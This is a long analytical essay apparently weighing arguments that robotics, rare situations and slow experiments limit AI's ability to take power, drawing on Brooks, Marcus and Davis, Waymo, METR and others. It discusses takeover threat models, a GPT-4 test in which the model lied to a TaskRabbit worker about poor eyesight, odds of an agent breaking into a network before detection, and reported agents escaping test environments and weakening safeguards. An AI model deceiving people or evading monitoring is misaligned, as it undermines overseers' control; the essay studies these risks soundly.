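Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who later co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thought symbolic AI was wrong to start with reasoning instead of movement and perception. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), which Buteau quotes in *Lessons from Rodney Brooks*, he pointed to how evolution "spent its time". Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, insects about 450 million years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago, so nearly 90 percent of the time passed before there were insects. Brooks inferred that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can move around and react to its surroundings.

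Rodney Brooks built robots in layers. The lowest layer kept the robot from bumping into things, the next made it wander, and a third sent it toward distant places it could see. Each layer linked sensors to motors without a central description of the world, and a higher layer could override a lower one. The robot looked again when something changed, which avoided the frame problem, the difficulty of stating in logic everything that an action leaves unchanged.

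Brooks also distinguished being situated from being embodied, which people often confuse, and repeated his 1991 definitions in his annual review of his own forecasts (Brooks 2026, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*). A robot is situated if the here and now of the world directly influences what it does. It is embodied if it has a body and its actions immediately affect what it senses. A program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers is neither. A robot that is thrown into the air and moves its limbs to stop itself spinning is embodied but not situated if it senses only its own rotation. By these definitions, an AI agent working on a live computer system is situated, although it has no body.

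Large language models are strong evidence against the idea that intelligence has to be built up from bodily skill. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, Brooks acknowledged that they had become proficient with "none of the long expected grounding in experience in the real world", and that this had made his head spin. The idea still has supporters. Hannas, Chang and colleagues reported in *China’s Embodied AI* (2025) that China is backing robots and drones with built-in AI partly as a path to general intelligence. That may be a good path, but it is evidently not the only way to build machines that reason.

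### The argument that a machine needs a body

In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), published four months after Bostrom's book, Brooks told readers to relax because robotics was so difficult. A malevolent AI would need a direct understanding of the world, a deep understanding of people, and "dexterous hands and/or other tools" that could outdo human ones. He thought each of these was harder than landing a winged aircraft on a branch, which engineers had only recently managed after a century of flight, and that building such an AI would most likely take centuries. In a later interview with the writer Martin Ford, published by Packt, he said that nothing in AI was "anywhere near as good as an insect", so he was not afraid of superintelligence arriving soon.

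Language models now have much of the understanding that Brooks expected to take centuries, which leaves the hands. The argument about hands has three premises:

1. Nobody can take power without affecting the physical world.
2. A machine can affect the physical world only through a body of its own.
3. Robot bodies will remain too clumsy for a long time.

Robots are clumsy, and power that never affected the physical world would be worth little. But the argument depends on its weakest claim, that a machine needs its own body. Presidents and company directors rarely do anything important with their hands. They give instructions that other people carry out. Brooks's own phrase "other tools" allows for a machine that acts through people in the same way.

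Software can send messages, move money, control networked equipment, break into equipment that should not be connected, and pay people to do the rest. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes a test in which the model messaged a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit and got the worker to solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight. Human testers had set up the exchange and operated the web browser, so the model was far from acting independently, but a plausible request was enough to get the worker to help.

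Brooks reports that when a passenger leaves a door open on one of Waymo's driverless taxis, an app called Honk offers somebody nearby about $20 to close it. He uses the example to show that the cars are less independent than they look, but it also shows that a machine's lack of hands matters little when people can be hired cheaply to do the physical work.

A defender of the argument can answer that computers depend on people to mine the metals, maintain the power plants, build the chip factories and replace the parts that fail. An AI system that killed these workers or drove them away would soon stop running. How many people it would need is uncertain. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research organization Epoch AI, mentions the view that factories have few bottlenecks left that call for manual dexterity, because specialized machines already do most of the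 repetitive handling. But people would be hardest to replace in construction and repair, where the work changes every day.

However, depending on workers has seldom stopped rulers from ruling. Around 1900, about a thousand senior British officials governed some 300 million people in India, relying on Indian clerks, soldiers and taxpayers. Workers can use this dependence as leverage only if they know whom they are working for and act together, and an electrician who repairs a data center for ordinary wages has no particular reason to refuse. The need for human hands is good protection against a machine whose goal requires it to keep running without people, but much weaker protection against one that governs through them. It might be no protection against a machine whose goal does not require it to keep running.

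### What robots could do in 2026

Rivière and Denain examined 14 tasks, looking at reliability, speed, cost and whether a robot could cope with new objects and places. They warned that many of the underlying figures were hard to verify from companies' demonstrations, and graded the tasks as follows:

| Stage in February 2026 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Commercial production | Picking varied items in a warehouse, underwater inspection |
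| Pilot use | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
| Working in the lab | Sorting packages, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Serious limits in the lab | Connecting cables inside a computer, inserting small objects such as keys, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |

Moving around requires less precision than handling things. A robot can be 10 centimeters off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Warehouse picking works because the company can arrange the warehouse around the robot, and roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems succeed more than 99 percent of the time. Elsewhere the results are narrow. One robot plugged in four types of rigid connector without a failure but took 27 seconds for each. Another held the planks of an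 IKEA shelf in position while a person put in all the screws. Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, but this matters less because they can work 20 hours a day. The main bottleneck was adapting to unfamiliar objects and places, which few demonstrations tested.

Simulated tests show the same gap between short tasks and whole chores. On RLBench, where a simulated robot learns 18 brief tasks from 100 demonstrations each, the best success rate rose from about 48 percent in 2022 to 89.4 percent, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). BEHAVIOR-1K uses long household activities that people said they wanted robots to do. The winning team in its 2025 competition completed only 12.4 percent of them, and a real kitchen would add difficulties such as worn motors and slippery plates.

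More recent results come mainly from manufacturers. The robot company Figure said in September 2026 that its humanoids had completed 56 percent of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, where they tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds (Salvador, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, 2026). A version trained without the company's recordings of human behavior completed 9 percent. Figure ran these trials itself, but the difference fits the view in Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) that the pace of progress will depend on high-quality training data.

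Robots are becoming cheaper and more common faster than they are becoming skillful. Chinese competition has lowered the price of many-fingered hands, but Wang (2026) reported in October, in *Robot hands get cheaper, but factories still want proof*, that makers had yet to show the hands could do industrial work reliably at a competitive cost. The market research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoid robots shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the year to that point, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Most of the growth came from theme parks, shops and public venues, where robots can make money by entertaining visitors.

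### Why hands are hard to train

Brooks argues in a 2025 essay that the methods that worked for language will not soon work for robot hands. His argument is mainly about touch. He has a commercial interest, since his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with makers of humanoids for investors' money.

In an experiment by Roland Johansson at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled and took about four times as long. The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Figure and Tesla announced that they would train their humanoids on video of people at work, which shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press.

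Brooks contrasted touch with speech, images and text, which engineers had learned to record and transmit in a form people could understand long before anyone trained a network on them. Nobody has done this for touch. He also thinks companies are training robots to learn the wrong thing. The usual method produces a rule for choosing the next movement from the current sensor readings, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

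A robotics researcher who commented on the essay drew a different lesson from the matches, noting that the woman had relied on touch all her life yet needed only about 20 seconds to find a way to manage without it. The researcher's group had built soft robot hands that could manipulate objects without sensors. Another reader pointed out that skeptics used to make the same argument about language, which also refers to things a computer never sees or feels.

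The comparison with language is a fair warning against saying "never". But language models could be trained on text from the internet, while every training example for a robot requires a physical robot or a detailed simulation, as Stanford HAI noted. Figure's 56 percent does not refute Brooks. His colleague Benjie Holson had already explained that towels are an easy case because a robot can fold them by opening and closing its hand, with an accuracy of one to three centimeters, and can see whether it has a grip. Finding a key in a bag by feel is a better test. Brooks praised university experiments that record touch along with movement, so his argument is about how long the work will take.

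### Brooks's forecasts

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published a list of dated predictions and promised to review them every year until 2050. The table shows the main ones about robots and AI, with his own assessments from January 2026 and a midyear update (Brooks, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*).

| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's assessment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Correct: language models in 2023 |
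| Conversational agent with long-term context | Lab 2023, in use 2025 | Too optimistic |
| Lab demonstration of a robot that carries a package from a van into a house | 2025 or later | No plausible demonstration |
| Lab demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 or later | None yet |
| Robot that helps old people with several physical tasks | 2028 or later | Correct, called early |
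| Dexterous hands generally available | 2030 to 2040 | Very slow progress |
| Robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog | 2048 or later | Still open |

Brooks concluded that he had done well but had been slightly too optimistic overall. He said he "nearly got wrong" the price of Bitcoin, because he had almost predicted when it would fall to $200, and he was surprised by how often SpaceX launched its Falcon 9 rocket. Neither involved robots. On whether he had foreseen language models, he answered "No and yes", because he had expected something big to come from ideas already in print but did not know what.

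Brooks's record on robots is good, but the scoring favors caution. A prediction that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year counts as correct unless it happens sooner, even if it never happens. Brooks was also generous to himself in scoring his prediction about the next big thing after deep learning, since language models are themselves deep learning. He was arguably too hard on himself about conversation, because by 2026 several chatbots kept notes on earlier exchanges. He was right about hands but badly wrong about reasoning. In 2014 he expected at best the "intentionality of a lizard" within 30 years, and 12 years later AI was proving famous theorems.

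In 2025 Brooks added a riskier forecast, writing in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* that the dexterity of robots in actual use would "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He has since said that robots' dexterity may still improve markedly by 2036.

### How long hands will matter

The claim that skilled hands are hard to build has held up better than the rest of the argument. Even if a laboratory built a good robot hand, it would not replace human workers at once, because manufacturers would still have to produce it in huge numbers. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), estimated that software usually takes 20 years or more to spread widely, hardware takes longer, and reshaping the world economy takes over 50 years.

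Those figures describe ordinary markets. Falcon 9 launches grew by 38 percent a year, which Brooks considers very high for complex technology. If humanoid shipments grew at that rate from about 50,000 in 2026, they would reach a million a year around 2035, or around 2031 if they doubled every year. By comparison, the world has more than three billion workers. But governments at war have moved much faster. Brooks's own scorecard includes an example: Germany fired 3,172 V-2 rockets in the last eight months of the Second World War in Europe. AI that is good at engineering could also shorten the research, and specialized machines might do many jobs without a humanlike hand.

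AI systems will therefore probably need large numbers of human workers into the 2030s, and perhaps well beyond. Until that changes, getting rid of people would deprive an AI system of labor it depends on, but the system could already get physical work done if it were able to pay or persuade people to do it.

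## Rare and unforeseen situations

Robots in 2026 still cope badly with unfamiliar objects and places, and some critics have argued that anything trained on past data shares this weakness. New situations keep arising that the data do not contain. Engineers call these situations the long tail. Each is rare, but together they are common enough to matter.

Suppose a car can encounter 10,000 kinds of odd situation, such as a mattress sliding off a truck or a horse on a bridge, and each kind occurs once in a million miles. Together they occur 10,000 times in a million miles, so the car encounters one every 100 miles on average.

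A fleet of cars would soon meet every kind of situation in a tail like this. If the situations occur at random, the fleet will have missed about 37 percent of the kinds after a million miles, and will almost certainly have met all of them after 20 million. But there might be 10 million kinds, each occurring once in a billion miles. A car would still meet an odd situation every 100 miles, but after 271 million miles the fleet would have missed 76 percent of the kinds, and a car would meet a new one about every 130 miles. A system that could handle only what it had already seen would need billions of miles of driving. Nobody knows which of these tails is more like real roads.

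### Marcus and Davis on the open-ended world

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who had both promoted the Winograd Schema Challenge, built a general case against the AI of their time on this difficulty. The argument of Marcus and Davis, in *Rebooting AI*, which came out in 2019, runs roughly as follows:

1. Neural networks learn statistical regularities from past data.
2. An open-ended world constantly produces situations unlike those data.
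3. Dealing with such situations takes an understanding of objects, causes and other people's aims, which statistics alone do not supply.
4. So these systems are reliable only in narrow settings that people have prepared for them.

They wrote that narrow AI systems "can't be trusted with anything that hasn't been precisely anticipated by their programmers" (quoted in getAbstract's review). They wanted researchers to build knowledge and reasoning into AI so that it would work more like the human mind.

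In March 2019, for example, Marcus and Davis found that Google Translate correctly put into French a sentence about an electrician who "works on Sunday", but made a mistake when they enclosed the sentence in quotation marks or changed the electrician to an engineer. By August it could handle the quotation marks but still mistranslated the engineer version. Each repair left similar errors in place, as one would expect of a program that had learned which words go together without learning what an engineer is. Current language models translate all these versions correctly without the built-in knowledge that Marcus and Davis thought necessary.

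The book also jokingly advised anyone who feared a robot uprising to close and lock the door, because robots have trouble with doorknobs. If that failed, it suggested scattering banana peels and nails on the stairs and waiting for the robot's battery to run out. An earlier *Scientific American* essay, "System Crashes Will Forestall the Robot Apocalypse," had also recommended closing the door.

The joke rests on a serious argument. If a machine fails whenever conditions change, people can defeat it by changing the conditions. This is the capability version of the argument from complexity, and it applied well to the robots of 2019. It does not apply to software, which does not need to open doors, or to later machines that adapt better. Marcus and Davis thought such machines were possible and wrote the book partly to explain how to build them. They worried more that people would give important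 jobs to unreliable machines. Marcus has since revised some of his views on the danger.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have been the longest public test of the argument. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, expected ordinary people to be riding in them within five years. In 2016 Ford promised cars without steering wheels for ride services by 2021, and Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017. None of this happened on time. In July 2019 Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dropped its plan to start a driverless taxi service that year, and the *New York Times* ran a headline calling self-driving cars "Way in the Future".

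Some early failures came from plain omissions. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. Investigators found that the software made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians. It classified Herzberg first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her movement, so it could not predict her path. Jaywalking is common, so better engineering could have prevented this without any progress on handling rare situations.

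An accident in San Francisco in October 2023 is a better example of the long tail. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but hit her too. The car's software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is the right response to nearly every minor crash, and very few drivers have had to consider whether someone was under the car. California suspended Cruise's permit, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi project the following year.

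Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By June 2026, according to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company also found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, Fortune, November 2026). The comparison counts every crash, whoever was at fault, and uses the average human crash rate for the same distance in the same areas.

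Waymo did this analysis itself, but an outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, also found fewer crashes. The rate per mile was 68 percent lower across four cities, according to the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The study counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police, so its percentage and Waymo's measure different things. Researchers had to discard about a quarter of the reported crashes because they were duplicates, had happened off public roads or were not crashes, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). No other major operator publishes its driverless mileage, so the result covers only Waymo.

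Four months after that study, California barred Waymo from its freeways. According to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), three of the company's cars had driven into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 on November 5, 2026. Another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reported that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles acted because "recurring incursions" into construction zones had continued despite corrective measures. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit on Route 101. It also stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets, its second such halt of the year according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

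### How a safer car can fail at a construction site

The crash record and the ban are compatible, because a crash rate is an average over all driving. Most human crashes happen in ordinary conditions, when the driver is drunk, tired, speeding or looking at a phone. A self-driving car without these failings can easily beat the human average, even if it handles unusual situations worse than people do.

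Suppose that over some distance human drivers have 100 injury crashes, 95 in ordinary conditions and 5 in unusual ones. A machine that had a tenth as many crashes in ordinary conditions but twice as many in unusual ones would have about 20 (9.5 + 10), or 80 percent fewer overall. The split is invented, but it shows why an excellent average is little evidence of safety in rare situations.

Driving into a closed lane also does not count as a crash unless the car hits something. People may be working on foot in that lane, so the state had good reason to act before anyone was hurt. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in late 2025, so most of its 271 million miles come from slower streets.

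Waymo's cars run the same software, so a gap in it can affect all of them at once, as the three cars on Route 101 illustrate. A human driver who misreads a set of cones has little effect on how the next driver reads them. In principle, one software correction can also fix the whole fleet, but Waymo's earlier corrections for construction zones had not been enough.

Marcus and Davis were right that rare situations would delay driverless cars for years. The cars nevertheless became safer than the average driver without understanding the world as people do. Waymo achieved this partly by limiting the unexpected situations its cars had to handle alone. The cars carry laser sensors and detailed maps, drive only within approved areas, stop when they cannot find a safe way forward, and can ask remote staff for advice. A machine seeking power over people could not limit itself to a few well-mapped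 cities, but it could also ask people for advice.

### Messy tasks

AI agents on computers also face a long tail of unexpected problems, such as missing files, misleading error messages and instructions that leave out something important. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, measured how much these problems hold agents back. The researchers collected 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research, timed skilled people on most of them, and had 12 leading models from 2019 to 2025 attempt the tasks.

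A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long people take. OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Horizons were four to six times shorter at a success rate of 80 percent, so a model that completed two-hour tasks half the time reached that rate only on tasks of about 20 to 30 minutes.

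Kwa and colleagues also rated the longer tasks for "messiness". They listed 16 features that make real work harder than a test, and gave a task one point for each feature it had. The features included:

- a novel situation
- surroundings that change even while the agent does nothing
- a limited resource that the agent can use up
- a good chance of an early mistake that nobody can undo

They then compared each task's success rate with the rate they would expect from its length alone. Each point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. A task with five of these features would have a success rate about 40 points lower than an equally long task with none.

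But among tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier half and the tidier half. A fixed barrier would have slowed or stopped progress on the messier tasks, and the researchers found no sign of this.

The finding covers only moderately messy work. The tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16 for messiness and none scored above 8, whereas Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. None of the tasks required an agent to cooperate or compete with people. However, the researchers had picked features they expected to trouble the models of the time, which probably exaggerates the effect of messiness.

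The failed attempts help explain the progress. In 12 of the 31 failures that researchers examined from a 2023 version of GPT-4, the model kept repeating an action that had already failed. OpenAI's o1, from a year later, did this in 2 of 32 failures. Half of o1's failures came from giving up or submitting an answer too early. Agents also tended to guess how a tool worked and read the manual only after an error. Better recovery from errors reduces the harm that rare situations do to an agent's performance, even when the agent has no new knowledge of the world.

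### Newer results on agents

The doubling of time horizons has not made agents dependable. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tests whether AI-written changes to open-source software meet standards set by the software's maintainers. Cognition, which produced the test and sells a coding agent, reported that models still struggle to infer what users intend, respect unstated constraints and anticipate the long-term consequences of a change. The best model in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5 percent. It had scored 54.6 percent on the previous version, which was easier because it had smaller tasks and looser standards.

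The length of a task can also be a poor guide to where the danger is. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that took 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only two changed anything outside the agent's own work: it renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. Repeated failures can also stretch a task of 20 operations to 80. An agent can still do its job after many harmless mistakes, but a single mistake in the wrong place can do real damage. People who supervise agents can therefore focus on checking the few actions that could do damage.

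OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated how often agents completed tasks for the company's researchers without human help. The table gives the results reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), grouped by how long a person would need for the task.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
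| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautioned that the increase does not measure ability alone, because researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. If researchers learned to hand over the tasks that agents do well, the agents improved less than the table suggests, but the company still got more work out of them.

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents working without human help completed 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. The long tail does not explain this difference in any simple way, since monitoring means dealing with the unexpected. Perhaps it is easier to notice that something has gone wrong than to write code that is fast, correct and compatible with the surrounding software.

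### Games without instructions

Software tasks resemble much of the text that models learn from, so they are an imperfect test of how models handle something new. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests this more directly. A player gets no instructions, so it has to work out what its actions do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a preview version in which each game had eight to ten levels and each new level added mechanics.

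The final evaluation of that preview allowed up to 96,000 actions per game, enough for a lot of blind trial and error. The designers wanted the full benchmark to compare how many actions people and machines need, because they consider learning quickly a basic part of intelligence (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

*ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) introduced the full benchmark as a test of whether systems can adapt to "unknown unknowns". People could solve every game in it, while leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 percent on the standard setup, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the same setup and 100 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November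 2026).

These scores are hard to reconcile with the claim that learned models fail at whatever their makers did not anticipate. Some of the gain may come from practice on similar games, since the designers had warned that developers expand training data to target a benchmark. But a system that learns new games quickly after practicing on others has acquired a general skill, and people also prepare for the unexpected by acquiring general skills.

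The games are still much simpler than a street. Each is a closed world with fixed rules that the player can discover by experimenting, and losing does little harm. A self-driving car cannot safely use trial and error to learn what an unfamiliar arrangement of cones means.

### When unreliability protects people

How much protection a failure gives depends on what happens afterward, so a machine that fails half the time might still be able to take power from people.

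An unreliable agent is much less dangerous when people notice its failures and act on them. Suppose an agent is trying to break into a computer network. Each attempt succeeds with probability p. With probability q, people notice the attempt and stop the agent for good. Otherwise nothing happens, and it tries again. The chance that it eventually gets in is p / (p + q). If p is 5 percent and q is 1 percent, the agent gets in 83 percent of the time, even though it fails at 19 attempts out of 20. If q is 20 percent, that falls to 20 percent.

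Running many copies has a similar effect. If each of 50 copies has an independent 5 percent chance of success, at least one succeeds 92 percent of the time. But copies of a model are not independent, because they have the same blind spots, like the three cars on Route 101. If all 50 fail for the same reason, the extra copies add nothing. Running more copies also gives people more chances to notice that something is wrong.

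An agent that can choose its moment has a further advantage over a driverless car, which has to deal with whatever is on the road. The agent can wait for familiar conditions, rehearse on a copy of the target's software and avoid the kinds of work it does badly, so its average success rate across all tasks understates what it can do. The people defending against it are the ones who have to handle rare and unforeseen situations, because they must be ready for every kind of attack at any time. After the Irish Republican Army failed to kill Margaret Thatcher in 1984, it told the British government that it had to be lucky only once, while the government would have to be lucky always.

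Unreliable agents have already got past safeguards. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company's agents had escaped from testing environments in at least 80 incidents, EconoTimes reported. In October, the company had disclosed that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behavior. That year, OpenAI's agents still failed at, or needed human help with, most research tasks that would take a person two to eight hours. Their unreliability did not prevent the reported incidents, though people found out about all of them and none gave an agent lasting power.

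Keeping power resembles driving more than breaking into a network does, because unforeseen problems keep arising. A system that had taken over a country's electricity grid would have to deal with storms, breakdowns and sabotage, and one bad mistake might give people a chance to shut it down. The long tail of rare events therefore protects people better against lasting rule by an unreliable machine than against a sudden attack by one. Even so, human rulers survive many events they never foresaw by leaving the details to people on the spot, and a machine with cooperative grid engineers could do the same.

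## Knowledge that only experiment can supply

Machines fail in rare situations that their data do not contain. Some skeptics have claimed more broadly that much of what a machine would need to know is in nobody's data and cannot be worked out by thinking alone. Somebody has to run an experiment to find out how a cell ages or how a new engine behaves at full power, and even a machine that thought a million times faster would have to wait for the result.

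Authors who argue this way rely on three premises, which they often run together:

- Experiments take time that faster thinking cannot shorten.
- Small errors grow so fast in chaotic systems that nobody can forecast them far ahead.
- The knowledge that makes people powerful is spread across a whole society, so a single mind cannot reproduce it alone.

Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a drug trial is slow even if nothing about it is chaotic, and weather is chaotic even though measuring the temperature takes only seconds.

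### Kelly and Pinker on thinking without testing

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of the technology magazine *Wired*, coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium, he quoted a scenario about the first AI smarter than people. Within hours the AI works out how to design artificial proteins, then emails orders to laboratories that make them. Two days later it receives by courier the parts of a microscopic machine that can build more advanced machines. Kelly wrote that "not much" would really happen the day after such an AI appeared.

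Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, thought that nobody could discover how cells age by reading all the existing literature, because the data that would settle the question did not exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and a cell's metabolism cannot be hurried. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulation only partly solves the problem. Kelly pointed out that a simulation can run faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out, and someone has to check whether the omission mattered.

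In 2008 Kelly accepted that a machine smarter than people might well exist by 2045, so he was defending the power version of the argument. He concluded, "Because thinkism doesn't work, you can relax." By 2017 he had added the capability version, arguing that intelligence has many dimensions and that no single machine would outdo people in all of them. He also conceded that AI would speed up science significantly and that the chance of a runaway superintelligence was "greater than zero".

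Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, made a similar case in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, which he adapted for Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*. Pinker thought that people who feared superintelligence were imagining something like Laplace's demon, a mythical being that calculates the whole future from the position and momentum of every particle. He argued that a real intelligence has to learn about "the messy world of objects and people" one subject at a time, by forming explanations and testing them, so understanding "does not obey Moore's Law", the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker added that the pace of events in the physical world determines how fast this learning can go. He also borrowed an example from the computer scientist Ramez Naam,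 in which an AI instantly designs a faster chip but then needs a factory, materials from all over the world and a lot of energy to make it.

Pinker had other reasons not to worry that were unrelated to complexity. The main one was that being smart is different from wanting to dominate, which Bostrom had already answered with the instrumental convergence thesis. Pinker also called the AI systems of the day idiot savants and knew of no project to build a general one, although OpenAI and DeepMind had both announced that aim.

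Kelly and Pinker were right that experiments take time. How much this slows a machine down depends partly on how many experiments it needs. Suppose a research project takes ten years, nine for experiments and one for thinking. A machine that thought instantly would still need nine years. If it could also skip two thirds of the experiments by choosing them better, it would finish in three years.

The need for new experiments also depends on the goal. Kelly's examples were aging, cancer and nuclear fusion, which nobody had mastered. Someone who wants power may not need any new science. Army officers who stage a coup usually use the weapons and telephones they already have.

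### Protein folding as a test

The scenario that Kelly mocked contained a testable claim. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Biologists could read a protein's sequence fairly easily, but they often needed months or years of laboratory work to find its shape. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* included a later version of the scenario, by Yudkowsky, in which an AI solves the folding problem by itself. Geist ridiculed the idea in 2015.

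There was also a theoretical reason to doubt that a program could predict protein shapes. *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that protein folding in its general form is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. But evolution tried enormous numbers of chains over billions of years and kept ones that fold, so a program that predicts the shapes of natural proteins need not solve the worst cases.

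In November 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won a contest in predicting protein structures, which the organizers judged against unpublished laboratory results. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, close to the accuracy of the laboratory methods. By 2022 the company had released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins without needing new experiments for any of them.

AlphaFold had learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out since the 1970s and deposited in a public archive. Kelly was therefore right that thought alone would not have been enough, but he had not allowed for how much an AI could learn from experiments that people had already done. Few fields have an archive so large, consistent and open, which limits how far anyone can generalize from AlphaFold.

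The scenario's AI also had to solve the reverse of the prediction problem, finding a chain that would do a chosen job. Watson, Juergens and colleagues (2023), in *De Novo Design of Protein Structure and Function with RFdiffusion*, used a learned model to design proteins that would stick to particular targets. In the laboratory, 19 percent of the designs worked, roughly a hundred times the rate of the group's earlier method. Researchers still had to make the proteins to find out which ones worked, but they had far fewer to make. Nobody has come close to designing a set of proteins that assembles itself into a general-purpose builder.

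### AI in the laboratory

By 2026 language models were directing some experiments. *GPT-5 Lowers the Cost of Cell-Free Protein Synthesis* (February 2026) describes how OpenAI connected its model to a robotic laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The goal was to make a protein as cheaply as possible using the working parts of broken-up cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures of ingredients, robots prepared and measured them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost was 40 percent below the previous best. People still handled the ingredients and helped improve the procedures, and the result covers only one protein and one production method.

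The robots tested about 6,000 mixtures a round on average. An AI with enough equipment can run a huge number of experiments at once, but it must wait for the results of one round before using them to plan the next. The wait is short when a reaction takes hours. But a laboratory mouse lives for two or three years, so six rounds of experiments that follow mice for their whole lives would take at least 12 years, however many mice and robots were available.

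Medicine shows the same contrast between design and testing. In a project begun in 2019, Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target for a lung disease and to design a drug, rentosertib, that acts on it. The company had a candidate ready for safety studies in about 18 months. In June 2025, it and its collaborators published a trial in which 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The results were encouraging, but the drug still needed larger trials.

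An AI without robots would have to work through people, and laboratory skill is partly know-how of the kind Dreyfus described. Active Site, a research organization that studies biological risks, tested how well language models can pass on this know-how. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the eight-week trial, in which 153 beginners attempted laboratory tasks like those involved in making a virus. Half could use language models and the internet, and the rest only the internet. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them. The models did seem to help with some individual steps, such as growing cells. They were also more than a year behind the best models of December 2026, and an AI that could hire trained technicians would not need to rely on beginners.

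Most AI experiments are computer runs, so researchers don't have to wait for cells or patients. Kelly correctly argued that designing better minds would take experiments and trial and error, but developers can speed up these experiments by adding computing power. Making the chips then becomes the slow part, as Naam's example suggests, though an AI that started with a large stock could make considerable progress before running short.

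### Knowledge that no single mind holds

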